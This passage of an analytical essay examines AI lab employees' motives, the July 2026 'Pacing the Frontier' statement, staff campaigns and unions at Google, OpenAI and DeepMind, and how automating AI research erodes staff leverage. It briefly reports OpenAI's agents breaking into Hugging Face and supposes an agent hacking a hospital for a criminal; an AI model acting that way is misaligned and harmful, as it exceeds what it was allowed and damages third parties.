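The pressure that makes developers fear for their jobs can also make them check AI's work less. Developers in the Microsoft survey were more willing to let AI make decisions on tasks that demanded more effort. One loved coding but wrote that "there is simply too much work to do" to keep doing it all personally. Several respondents in de Souza Santos and colleagues' study said managers expected faster delivery because the team now had AI.

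Suppose a developer can spend five hours a day reviewing changes. With ten changes, each gets 30 minutes. If AI raises the number to 30, each gets ten minutes, and the developer will probably miss more faults even though they still approve every change themselves. A developer who fears the next round of layoffs has another reason to approve quickly, because managers notice output. Job insecurity could therefore make developers more likely to support requiring human sign-off, but less careful when they review changes.

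People who gain from automation may see review as a delay, for example a product manager whose bonus depends on a launch date, or perhaps a developer with shares in the company. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, people who expected to save money favoured more automation. But Rost and Stephany found that firms already using more kinds of AI rated human review slightly higher, by about 0.06 points for each additional kind. These firms may have seen more of AI's mistakes. Researchers at frontier labs can both gain and lose from automation, since they may own shares in the company that is automating their research.

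### Does a selfish motive spoil a safeguard?

A reviewer who wants to keep their job can catch just as many faults as one who cares only about users. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI tools introduce 20 serious faults into a product each month, and that each fault costs users $8,000. A reviewer who catches half of them prevents $80,000 of harm. If the reviewer costs the company $15,000 a month, the review is worthwhile whatever the reviewer's reasons for supporting it.

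Developers' motives matter more when the facts change. If a better model makes only two serious faults a month, the same reviewer prevents $8,000 of harm but costs more than that. A cautious developer would then agree to drop the review or move it to riskier work, while someone protecting a job would have a reason to keep defending it. Self-interest can also lead developers to oppose an automated test that would catch faults they miss. Managers who want to cut staff have the opposite bias and may declare the model safe too early.

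A company can avoid much of this argument by measuring how well human review works. It could plant known faults in AI-written code and count how many the reviewers catch, how many an automated test catches, and how many get past both. Developers who are sincerely worried about quality should welcome this measurement, although some would reasonably fear that managers would use the results to decide who to fire.

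Junior jobs are harder to judge this way, because their contribution to safety comes later. Choudhuri and colleagues argue that companies should keep some entry-level work as practice, since people build judgement by doing the tasks that AI could most easily take over. A rule reserving such work for beginners would look like job protection, and it might catch no extra faults for several years. Its benefit would come when today's experienced reviewers retire and need replacing.

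## Why do frontier lab staff support measures that could slow their own work?

Staff at frontier labs are automating their own work faster than most developers are. Axios reported that Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of its code. Yet in July, hundreds of Anthropic's employees joined colleagues at rival labs in asking the US government to prepare ways of slowing AI development. They may have feared for the public, for their own jobs or for their company's position. These motives are hard to separate because any of them could lead someone to sign the request.

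### Interviews about automating AI research

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that can do AI research. Some people expect these systems to cause an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI builds a better one until the process no longer needs people. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier labs, four had left one, and nine were academics.

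Twenty of the 25 participants called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews, participants said it would make the other risks worse, mostly by bringing them on sooner. In 17, they worried that regulators, institutions and human understanding would fall behind. The loss of human relevance or employment came up in only six interviews, as did the concentration of power. A professor, not a lab employee, made the bluntest remark about jobs. He said that once AI improved itself, companies would need fewer researchers and "You become irrelevant".

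These counts show how often a subject came up, not how much it mattered to anyone. The interviewers asked about risks and governance but had no question about participants' own careers, so more than six may have worried about their jobs.

Participants disagreed about "red lines", fixed limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if an AI system crosses them. A nonprofit researcher pointed out that a limit precise enough to enforce, such as a score on a particular test, may have little to do with the danger it is meant to prevent. A lab researcher expected verification to be "a nightmare". Another thought that any limit chosen now would look silly later, and that banning a harmless step could itself do damage.

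Transparency was more popular. Participants suggested that labs should have to report how far they have automated their research and let outsiders see more of how they use their most capable models internally. Seeing internal use matters a good deal because half of the 20 participants who gave a clear view expected labs to keep models that can do AI research to themselves. Field and colleagues write in their summary that almost all participants favoured transparency measures, but they count only five who clearly preferred these to fixed limits. Reporting also burdens a lab much less than stopping would, so a researcher who favours it may still oppose anything that would slow their own work.

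Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 (14 per cent) agreed to take part. The sample was not random, and ten of the participants came through personal recommendations and contacts from a training programme in AI safety research, which also funded the study. Claude sorted the transcripts by position for the charts, including those on risk and red lines. Field alone identified the themes, so nobody measured whether a second reader would have agreed. The study is better evidence of how researchers reason than of how many hold each view.

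### What people can say at a lab and at a university

All participants from frontier labs said they regularly discussed these scenarios with colleagues. One said that leaders "bring them up on their own and encourage us to think about them". Academics described nearly the opposite. A PhD student said that anyone who raised such ideas at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor said that academics treat scepticism as a sign of knowledge, so someone who doesn't criticise seems to know too little.

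Lab researchers more often thought the path to automated AI research was clear, while academics more often saw large obstacles. A former lab researcher attributed this difference to experience, since people inside the labs had heard many arguments that progress would stall and had seen them proved wrong. More sceptical participants replied that labs answer to investors and have reason to exaggerate what their models will do. Participants at labs also said that "deep believers" tend to leave academia for the labs. These explanations could all be true. Labs attract people who already expect an intelligence explosion, and those people then work with colleagues who treat the idea as ordinary.

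This culture makes it easy for lab staff to say that AI may be catastrophic, but not necessarily to say that next week's launch should wait or to discuss an incident with outsiders, which is closer to what OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026 were about.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), a much larger survey of the whole field, found a similar mixture of worry and disagreement among 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Most agreed that research on reducing AI's risks deserved a higher priority, but they disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. The survey took place in 2023, when AI could do far less AI research, and what most lab staff have seen since then could have changed their minds. There seems to be no public survey of a random sample of frontier lab staff on these questions,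 so the comparison between labs and universities is based mainly on a few interviews.

### The request to the US government

In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published on 28 July 2026, lab employees write that AI could make the world dramatically better but that this is not guaranteed. They say the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI's capabilities might then grow faster than people can understand or control. They argue that society may therefore need the option to slow down and make time for security and oversight, but that no company or country wants to slow down alone and the world lacks the tools to slow everyone together.

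Their one request is that the US government support international work on technical tools and forms of governance that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They do not describe the tools. Experts interviewed for *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) said that labs wanted a neutral way to check that a slowdown was really happening and that every company was following the same rules.

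The signatories did not ask any company to slow down now. They set no date or capability level at which a slowdown should start, and they made no promises for themselves or their employers. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that he had talked to many of them and "they don't want a pause". The signatories also did not ask for job protection against dismissal or automation.

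Such a modest request could attract people who disagreed about how dangerous AI development was and whether to slow it down. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic commented that he did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that a careless attempt to pace AI could do more harm than good, and signed because he preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called building AI smarter than people without international controls "insane and suicidal". A signature is therefore evidence that someone wanted the option to slow down, but not that they wanted to use it.

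### Who signed

The list had 1,134 signatories on 28 July, when akrolsmir (2026), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, copied it. The statement's page later listed 1,171, and the total passed 1,200 the next day. The table uses akrolsmir's copy, which has counts by company.

| Employer | Signatories | Share of all signatories | Approximate staff | Share of staff who signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
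| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | No reliable figure | Unknown |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | Under 10,000 | At least 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 200,000 | 0.1% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | 72,000 | 0.09% |
| Others | 18 | 2% | | |

The staff figures are rough. Those for OpenAI and Google's parent company come from Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (February 2026), and OpenAI may have grown since. Meta's is inferred from Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, which reported that a 10 per cent staff cut amounted to about 8,000 people. Anthropic's share would be above 3.3 per cent unless it employed more than about 16,000 people.

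Comparing these percentages directly would be unfair to Google and Meta, because most of their employees are not involved in training frontier models. A fairer comparison would count only AI staff, but the companies do not publish how many they have. The signatories also included people who were not researchers, such as a recruiter and an account executive at Anthropic and a network engineer at Meta.

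The statement also does not show what lab staff in general think. Perhaps 96 per cent of OpenAI's employees had not signed it when akrolsmir copied the list. Some may have opposed it, but others may have been busy, unaware of it or unwilling to sign anything.

### The companies' answers

*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the statement. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its language, and two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it. Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic founders signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Meta itself declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

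OpenAI's endorsement committed it to very little. That month, OpenAI also signed another open letter, which Microsoft had organised to defend open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Willison, in *Open letters about AI development*, reads that letter as an attempt to discourage the government from limiting such models. A company can support both letters without contradicting itself, but a slowdown is harder to enforce once capable models are freely available.

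Company leaders went further in September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei published an essay calling for slower development and that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, all backed it the same Saturday. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know the appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour the companies they are supposed to restrain.

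Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, objected three days later, arguing that labs already have good reason to make their models safe. "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them", he wrote, as quoted in *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls* (Kitson, 2026). *扎克伯格加入AI安全论战* (胡含嫣, 2026), an article for the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻, reports that he also argued that labs face heavy legal liability if their models cause harm. He said Meta had delayed its Muse model for months to work on safety and security, and had not asked other companies to go first. He agreed with Amodei that labs should bring in independent evaluators, and thought the safest course was to spend most computing power on serving users instead of racing to build AI that improves itself.

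Zuckerberg's market argument works best for faults that customers notice. A customer will stop using an agent that deletes their files. But an agent that breaks into a hospital's computers for a criminal is doing what its user wants, and the hospital is not Meta's customer. Liability covers some of this gap if a court can trace the harm to the model and the company can afford to pay for it. His point about Muse is stronger, since a lab that wants more time for safety can sometimes just take it.

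*You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down* (Barmann, 2026) suggests that Zuckerberg objects to a slowdown because Meta is behind and needs to catch up. That may be his motive, but it does not make his argument wrong, and people can also suspect the leading companies of arguing from self-interest.

### Would slowing down protect the leaders?

A slowdown can help or hurt the leading lab, depending on the rule. Suppose one lab is six months ahead of another. If a rule makes everyone's research take twice as long, the second lab will need a year to reach the first lab's current position, so the lead doubles. If the rule instead stops any lab that reaches a certain capability, the leader stops first and the second lab catches up six months later. Staff with shares in the leading lab therefore have a financial reason to support the first rule and oppose the second. *Pacing the Frontier*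 does not indicate which kind of rule the signatories would get.

The signatures fit the idea of protecting a lead fairly well. Three-quarters of the signatories worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, and few worked at Meta. But the chief scientists of Meta and of Thinking Machines, a younger lab, also signed, and neither lab had an obvious lead to protect. Amodei acknowledges that a slowdown could also give a lead away. Berkowitz quotes his warning that American companies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of China's, or Chinese projects would overtake them.

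The wish to bind rivals has much more direct support, because the signatories give it as their reason for going to the government. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does". Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, added that antitrust rules, which limit agreements between competitors, also get in the way of coordination. This explains why employees wrote to Washington and not just to their own executives, but not why they wanted the option to slow down, because a lab that saw no danger in its research would have no use for a rule that slowed everyone.

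### Fear of harm and fear of replacement

Most of the people who gave reasons wrote about danger to the public, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI. The timing is consistent with this concern, since OpenAI had disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face only a week earlier. A data engineer at Meta called it "a clear and undeniable warning sign".

By contrast, none of the 70 comments in akrolsmir's copy mentions fear for the writer's own job, although a few refer to labour markets or economic shocks in general. Two commenters described in detail how AI is automating their own work. Alex Cloud of Anthropic wrote that a year earlier he had written his own code, but now he gives Claude instructions and it runs experiments for him. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pre-training at Anthropic, wrote that the models do more of the work every month. Both expressed worry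 about the effects on society, not on themselves.

People rarely admit to self-interest in public statements, so the signatories' silence about jobs is weak evidence about their motives. Self-interest is plausible because a slower transition to automated AI research would also keep human researchers useful for longer. But protecting their jobs is an unlikely motive for some signatories. Amodei and his co-founders are not in danger of losing their jobs to a coding agent, as a junior engineer might be. Many researchers also own enough equity to live without a salary, and a slowdown could reduce its value.

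A survey could separate the fear of losing a job from the fear of dangerous models by offering lab staff a choice between two rules. One would limit how much AI research a lab may automate but let people work as fast as they liked. The other would cap the computing power for each new model, whether people or AI did the research. Staff protecting their jobs should prefer the first, while those worried about dangerous models should prefer whichever rule seemed more likely to prevent them. The survey would need to be anonymous, and it would work best if it included a question about how secure people thought their jobs were.

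### How much did a signature cost?

Signing was unusually safe for most of these people. An employee at Anthropic could see the chief executive's name near the top of the list, and one at OpenAI could see the chief scientist's. An employer's endorsement brings q, the chance of a penalty in the speaking-up rule, close to zero. Even a tiny chance of a penalty can outweigh the benefit of signing, because one more signature achieves so little. Suppose an engineer would pay $200,000 for a working agreement to slow AI, and one extra signature raises the chance of getting it by one in 100,000. The expected benefit of signing is then $2, which a one-in-150,000 risk of a $300,000 penalty would cancel out.

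An earlier statement shows how few lab employees sign when their leaders do not. In October 2025, campaigners called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it could be safe and the public supported it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) found that six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind, four of OpenAI and none of Meta had signed. No leader of the four companies had signed.

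The number of Anthropic signatories rose from six in 2025 to 533 in 2026, but employer approval was not the only thing that changed. The 2025 campaigners wanted a ban, which many of the 2026 signatories would have refused to support. Models had also improved a great deal in the nine months between, and OpenAI's agents had broken into another company. The Google signatories are better evidence of how much approval matters. Google did not publicly endorse the 2026 statement at the time, but 191 of its employees still signed. However, like Anthropic's staff, they had senior colleagues on the list.

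Approval did not remove every worry about signing. Of the first 1,134 signatories, 267 stayed anonymous, including some at Anthropic. They may have wanted to avoid harassment, or to avoid putting off future employers who disagree. One of those at Anthropic wrote that society is not prepared for AI, "and that terrifies me".

### Hiring people who already worry

Labs may also have many worried staff because they hire people who are already worried. Anthropic's reputation for safety attracts people who worry about AI. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon moved there from OpenAI because of that reputation. If hiring explains much of the difference between companies, Anthropic's staff should have been more worried than average before they arrived, and working there need not have changed anyone's mind.

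Meta's list supports the same conclusion. At least 14 of its 62 signatories gave a job title in safety, security, integrity or risk, a much higher proportion than is plausible for the company's whole workforce. These people chose work that involves thinking about what can go wrong, but they also see test results that colleagues do not, so their jobs may have made them more worried.

The companies had employed most of these people for some time, so hiring cannot explain why so many acted in the same week. Most likely, labs had gathered many people who already feared the consequences of their work, the events of July made that fear more urgent, and their employers' approval then made it easy to sign.

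### Why they keep building it

Critics struggle to square these fears with the same people's work. Thompson writes that, judging by their words, AI's leaders are "begging the world to force them to hit the brakes", but then go back to building more powerful AI. He imagines a future species reading their open letters and concluding that these leaders were "poisoned by the conviction that they had no choice". In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg similarly writes that he cannot see why people who think AI will take most jobs and leave humans largely irrelevant "would rush to build that future".

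The signatories give several reasons in their comments. Some expect AI to turn out well, including Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, who still thinks the chance of a catastrophe is high enough to take seriously. Others, like Hadfield, think the danger lies ahead, so they can consistently work on AI now and ask for a way to slow it later. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google wrote that he had dedicated his career to making AI safe because it could go very well or very badly.

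Many also believe that stopping on their own would be useless. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". This is the replaceability argument again, and it is weaker for researchers with scarce skills than for most workers.

A researcher could consistently give these answers if they most wanted every lab to slow down and, failing that, wanted the most careful lab to be in front. Such a person would sign the statement and keep working at their lab. But this position depends on their own lab being the most careful one. People at several labs seem to believe this of theirs, and it can be true of only one, so most of them must be wrong. The position also gives a stronger reason to work on safety than to make models more capable, unless a careful lab needs to stay ahead to have any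 influence.

Coxon had also signed *Pacing the Frontier*, six weeks before he resigned. Evan Hubinger, another signatory, responded to the resignation by saying "Jacob is correct" and stayed at the company. Joseph had written in July that a rapid acceleration might be dangerous for society, and he led the pre-training work that Coxon gave up.

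## What can organised staff make a company do, and for how long?

Most of the lab employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 had their employer's approval. Staff who want something their employer opposes need labour leverage, the power that comes from what the company would lose if they stopped work or left. Staff at Google and OpenAI have tried to use it in at least six campaigns since 2018.

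| Campaign | Demand | Numbers | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, Google, 2018 | End a Pentagon drone contract | Thousands signed, several resigned | Petition, resignations | Google did not renew the contract |
| OpenAI, November 2023 | Reinstate Sam Altman, replace the board | More than 700 of about 770 staff | Threat to join Microsoft | Altman returned within five days |
| Project Nimbus, Google, 2024 | End a contract with Israel's government | About 50 dismissed | Office protests | Google kept the contract |
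| Google and OpenAI, February 2026 | No mass surveillance or unsupervised killing | Nearly 1,000 at Google, over 100 at OpenAI | Open letter | Both companies signed Pentagon deals |
| Google, April 2026 | No classified military work | More than 600 | Letter to the chief executive | Google signed a deal |
| Google DeepMind UK, from May 2026 | Limits on military use, a right to refuse projects | 98% of the votes by union members | Union recognition, possible "research strikes" | Staff ballot expected soon |

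### From Project Maven to the letters of 2026

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme to bring AI into drone operations. Nolan (2026) reports in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that Google gave up its Maven contract after a staff petition and resignations. Google also published a commitment not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

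Palantir, a data analysis company, took over the contract from Google, and the Pentagon kept the programme going. Lovely notes that the Pentagon has since used Maven to run Anthropic's AI in classified settings. Staff had won a commitment that Google could withdraw once the consequences of breaking it were small enough. Google quietly removed it from its website in February 2025, less than seven years after publishing it.

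The OpenAI revolt was much faster and more complete. In November 2023, the company's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all the staff then threatened to follow him to Microsoft unless the directors brought him back and resigned. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered all of them jobs, so they would have lost little by leaving. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

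Staff also had money at stake, because the crisis endangered an imminent sale of their shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Nobody can say how many people signed for the money, how many out of loyalty to Altman, and how many because the directors had barely explained themselves.

Brookings lists the OpenAI staff revolt among the signs of AI workers' power, alongside their objections to military contracts. But this power can also weaken safety. OpenAI had given its nonprofit board control so that directors could overrule commercial interests, and the revolt showed that the directors could not dismiss the chief executive against the wishes of staff. The staff therefore weakened a check that might have mattered in a later dispute. They did not defeat a particular safety measure, because the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety, according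 to the interim chief executive, Emmett Shear.

Google's staff had no such success in 2024, when employees held sit-ins at its offices to protest Project Nimbus. Under this $1.2 billion contract, signed in 2021, Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to Israel's government. Google dismissed about 50 people. Sit-ins that disrupt an office for a few hours threaten a company less than a mass departure, which can stop it from building its product.

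The two letters of 2026 followed a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which had refused to supply its models without guarantees against domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In the first letter, in February, employees of Google and OpenAI asked for similar limits. In the second, in April, Google staff asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to keep the company's AI out of classified work. Google then agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose".

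Several things had changed since Maven. Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs, cost-cutting and spending on AI had weakened their bargaining power. Refusing the Pentagon had also become riskier. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and ordered defence contractors to stop using its products, so Google risked more than one contract by giving in to its staff. And only about 0.5 per cent of Google's workforce signed the first letter, whereas over 90 per cent of OpenAI's had signed their own letter in 2023. Any of these differences could have weakened the staff's influence, so the cases cannot show which mattered most.

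Private persuasion did no better than the letters. Turner's July 2026 essay *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes a campaign inside the company against the Pentagon deal. He drafted a framework of red lines and oversight for government AI contracts, which experts in military and surveillance law reviewed, and took his case to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. By his account, senior managers insisted that Google would not give in, nobody evaluated the framework, and the company quietly signed the deal.

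ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026) reports that union leaders delivered the petition in July, when more than 100 employees rallied outside the company's headquarters. The petition had about seven times as many signatures as the April letter seeking limits on military work. The comparison is rough because layoffs can affect anyone at Google, while most of its staff have nothing to do with military contracts. Layoff protections could also help employees who want limits on military work, since people who are harder to dismiss can object at less risk.

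### The union at Google DeepMind

In early May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at Google DeepMind in London voted to seek recognition, which would require Google to negotiate with the CWU and a second union, Unite. The vote was 98 per cent in favour, but only members voted, so it is not clear from the result how many of the roughly 1,000 staff agreed.

In their published demands, the members asked Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI, restore the commitment it had dropped in 2025, create an independent ethics oversight body, and give each employee the right to refuse projects on moral grounds. They did not ask for higher pay. CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) attributes the campaign to widespread concern about the dropped commitment.

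Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service. The offer opened a period of 20 working days, which the two sides could extend (Reuters, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*, 2026). If the talks fail, the unions can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, which can force an employer to recognise them. The employer can challenge the application if it thinks the unions do not meet the requirements (British government, *When the union applies for statutory recognition*).

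By 1 December, a ballot on union recognition was approaching. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reported that the unions would represent 1,200 people if most voters said yes. Organisers hoped for a turnout above half. If 600 people voted and 301 said yes, about a quarter of the office would have won recognition for everyone. A strike by that quarter would be a much weaker threat than the one OpenAI's staff made.

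The unions could also win the ballot without gaining a say over military work. DeepMind's management argues that staff can negotiate only over matters such as pay, hours and holidays, and the law largely supports this. Those three subjects are all that an employer must bargain over when the Committee imposes recognition, although the two sides can agree to add others. Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) quotes Google describing the request it had declined as one to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday". The unions listed the same three subjects in Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*, which they need to show the Committee that most workers support them.

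Recognition would therefore give staff an organisation, a legal right to be heard on pay and a way to plan joint action. They would still need leverage to win a right to refuse weapons work. British courts do not normally enforce a collective agreement unless the parties have stated in writing that it is binding, but an employee can enforce a term that becomes part of their own contract, so that right would be harder to withdraw if it were written into 1,200 contracts than if it were a commitment on a website.

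Some members have considered research strikes, in which staff would avoid work likely to improve Gemini significantly but keep making minor updates so that managers would not notice. Lovely takes this description from The Guardian, which first reported the vote. The method suits research because managers cannot easily tell when a scientist is withholding good ideas.

But secrecy makes a strike a poor bargaining tool. Managers who do not notice its effects have no reason to offer anything, and those who do may attribute them to difficulties in the research. The organisers partly solve this by discussing the idea publicly, so that Google knows a strike might happen but not who would take part. British law also generally protects strikers from dismissal only if their union has held a ballot and given the employer notice, and a strike cannot meet the notice requirement if it is secret.

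One employee's resignation has already had a visible effect. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on routing power through electricity grids. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she stopped working the day after Google announced its Pentagon deal, using sick leave and holiday. She resigned in October, telling colleagues that racing to deploy AI agents in today's society would be "a net evil".

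Liguori also published DeepMind's employment contract for researchers, which bars them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is now looking to amend the clause, including for existing staff. Employees told her that the bad publicity may also have made managers more cautious about opposing the union. Amending the clause would be a much smaller concession than leaving a military contract, which is probably why one person could achieve it.

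Other unions can now recruit more easily, because of a law that coincided with the campaign and perhaps because of the campaign itself. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reported in November that Google would let a third union, Prospect, recruit staff in its UK offices after Parliament gave unions a right to enter workplaces. Prospect could bring in people who would never have joined the CWU, or it could divide the staff between rival unions.

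Technology workers rarely join unions. Steinhorn cites US unionisation rates of 3.7 per cent for computing and mathematical occupations and 10 per cent for other industries, and attributes the gap partly to high pay and stock options. DeepMind's organisers think American lab staff worry more about AI destroying humanity than about military contracts, but they think that worry could also start a union movement. One organiser said some people at Anthropic were becoming interested in organising.

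### The price of saying no

A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff leverage had never been very direct. Staff pointed out a problem and then made the project so costly to continue that the company was better off dropping it. A company that thinks this way will concede when

r × W × (1 − a) > C

C is the company's loss from making the concession, W is its loss from the delay a walkout would cause, r is the chance that staff will walk out if the company refuses, and a is the share of W that AI can prevent by doing the absent staff's work.

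Suppose staff want their lab to give up a contract worth $50 million, and a walkout would delay its next model at a cost of $120 million. If the company is sure they will walk out and AI cannot replace them, it saves $70 million by conceding. If AI can cover 70 per cent of the lost work, the walkout costs only $36 million and the company refuses. Refusing becomes the less expensive choice once AI can cover more than about 58 per cent of the work, even if the staff are just as numerous, angry and united as before.

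Doubt about the threat has the same effect as automation. If managers think there is only a 40 per cent chance of a walkout, its expected cost is $48 million and they refuse even without help from AI. At OpenAI in 2023, r was close to 1 because nearly everyone had signed and Microsoft was waiting to hire them. The Google letters did not threaten a walkout, so the company had little reason to expect one.

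The rule also limits what staff can win. The same walkout could not persuade a lab to cancel a product worth $2 billion. Lovely thinks AI workers have a lot of influence over whether their employers sign a Pentagon contract, but does not expect them to turn the labs away from their main goal of automating human work. A company may also refuse a cheap demand because it expects that giving in would encourage more expensive ones.

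Lovely argues that AI researchers' leverage is temporary. They are very hard to replace, but they are building systems that could replace them. If they succeed, he writes, "your leverage goes away first, then ours". He concludes that they should use their leverage while they have it. DeepMind's organisers agree, and told Steinhorn that they want a union before companies can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable too.

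### How much of the research AI already does

AI now does much of the labs' research, though usually with a person in charge. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) collected the companies' own figures in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. In November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 days of AI agents' work for every day of human work.

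The share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude "leads" is a better measure of how replaceable researchers are than the code AI writes, because a researcher may contribute most by deciding what code to write. That share rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. In work that Claude "leads", AI agents complete most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct mistakes and approve the results.

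If AI could carry on all of this work during a walkout, but nothing else, it would prevent 26 per cent of the damage in the example above. The walkout would still cost about $89 million, so the company would concede. The 26 per cent figure is probably too high, because the agents would have lost their human supervisors. But a share that grew so quickly in six months could soon pass 58 per cent. Anthropic produced these estimates itself, and other labs use different measures, so nobody can say whether those labs are at the same point.

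Automation could also make a walkout more damaging before making it harmless. Research moves only as fast as its slowest stage, which is now often a person. Anthropic reports that Claude's sessions spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input. If AI triples what each researcher achieves but still needs that researcher's direction, a walkout that cost $120 million before would cost about $360 million. Staff leverage would then rise until AI agents could direct themselves, and fall after that.

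The labs are trying hard to remove the delay caused by steps that still need people. As they automate each step, the remaining human steps take up a larger share of the total time, so automating those becomes more worthwhile. *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (Piper, 2026) reports that OpenAI has said it is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Pistillo and colleagues write that frontier companies expect to remove the last human from the process between 2027 and 2028. The companies setting these targets benefit from sounding close to success, but staff planning a union still need to take the targets into account.

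*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that would help show how quickly this is happening. Companies could report how many researchers they employ, how those researchers spend their time, and how much of the research budget goes to computing instead of people. Chan and colleagues want these figures mainly to track AI progress and oversight, but they would also roughly indicate how much leverage staff have. A strike would be much less of a threat to a lab that had doubled its research output with half as many researchers.

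### Who would lose leverage first?

Safety researchers may have had little leverage to lose to automation. If a lab's safety team walked out, the people training the next model could carry on, and some launches might happen sooner. If the walkout cost the company only $5 million, it would refuse a $50 million demand whether or not AI could do safety research. On this view, labs fund safety work partly to satisfy the capability researchers they need to keep, and automation will change the safety team's position only when it reaches capability research. OpenAI's closure of its superalignment team in 2024 fits this view, since the company kept releasing new models.

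Some capability researchers chose their employer because of its safety work and might leave if the company dismantled it, so the argument goes too far if it treats them and safety staff as separate groups. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, worked on pre-training. Business customers and regulators also expect safety tests, so a company that lost everyone who could run them might have to delay a launch. Safety staff have more leverage when their colleagues would leave too or when the law requires their work.

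Senior researchers may keep their leverage longer than most staff. Pistillo and colleagues found that companies had delegated decision-making to AI less than any other part of research. People still set the general direction and decide whether to start an expensive training run or release a model. In their summary, Pistillo and colleagues write that companies are increasingly handing decisions about safety and deployment to AI agents, but their detailed discussion describes only early signs of this. In one Anthropic project, AI agents designed every experiment and people contributed little except the direction of the research.

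A lab might therefore end up depending on 20 people instead of 2,000. Those 20 could stop its work and would agree on a demand much more easily. But they would probably be the employees with the most equity and the closest ties to management, so they might use their leverage to protect the company's value. Chan and colleagues warn that if labs need far fewer researchers, a handful of people could decide to develop dangerous capabilities with few internal or external checks. Today, such a plan needs the cooperation of many employees, any of whom could refuse or tell someone.

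Staff at DeepMind's London office seem to be in a strong position for now. Steinhorn reports that the office has not laid anyone off in years and that its personnel department worries a lot about losing staff. New researchers also need time to learn the systems, which may be out of date once they are trained. Liguori argues that labs "cannot afford strikes" because models like Gemini need continuous maintenance. But maintenance may be one of the easier jobs to automate, so her argument will probably weaken sooner than the one about scarce talent.

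### Do committed people bargain badly?

Some safety researchers may fail to use their leverage because they want the work so much. *It will cost you nothing to bribe a utilitarian*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this argument with a mock-formal model. Its author calls it a joke that nevertheless "captures a true dynamic".

The model has one AI company and a group of utilitarians, people who judge an action only by how much good it does. The company wants to hire enough utilitarians to look responsible to governments and the public. In return, the utilitarians want the company to do more for safety. The post calls this extra effort, which is separate from salary, a safety premium. In the model, the utilitarians could find comparable jobs elsewhere.

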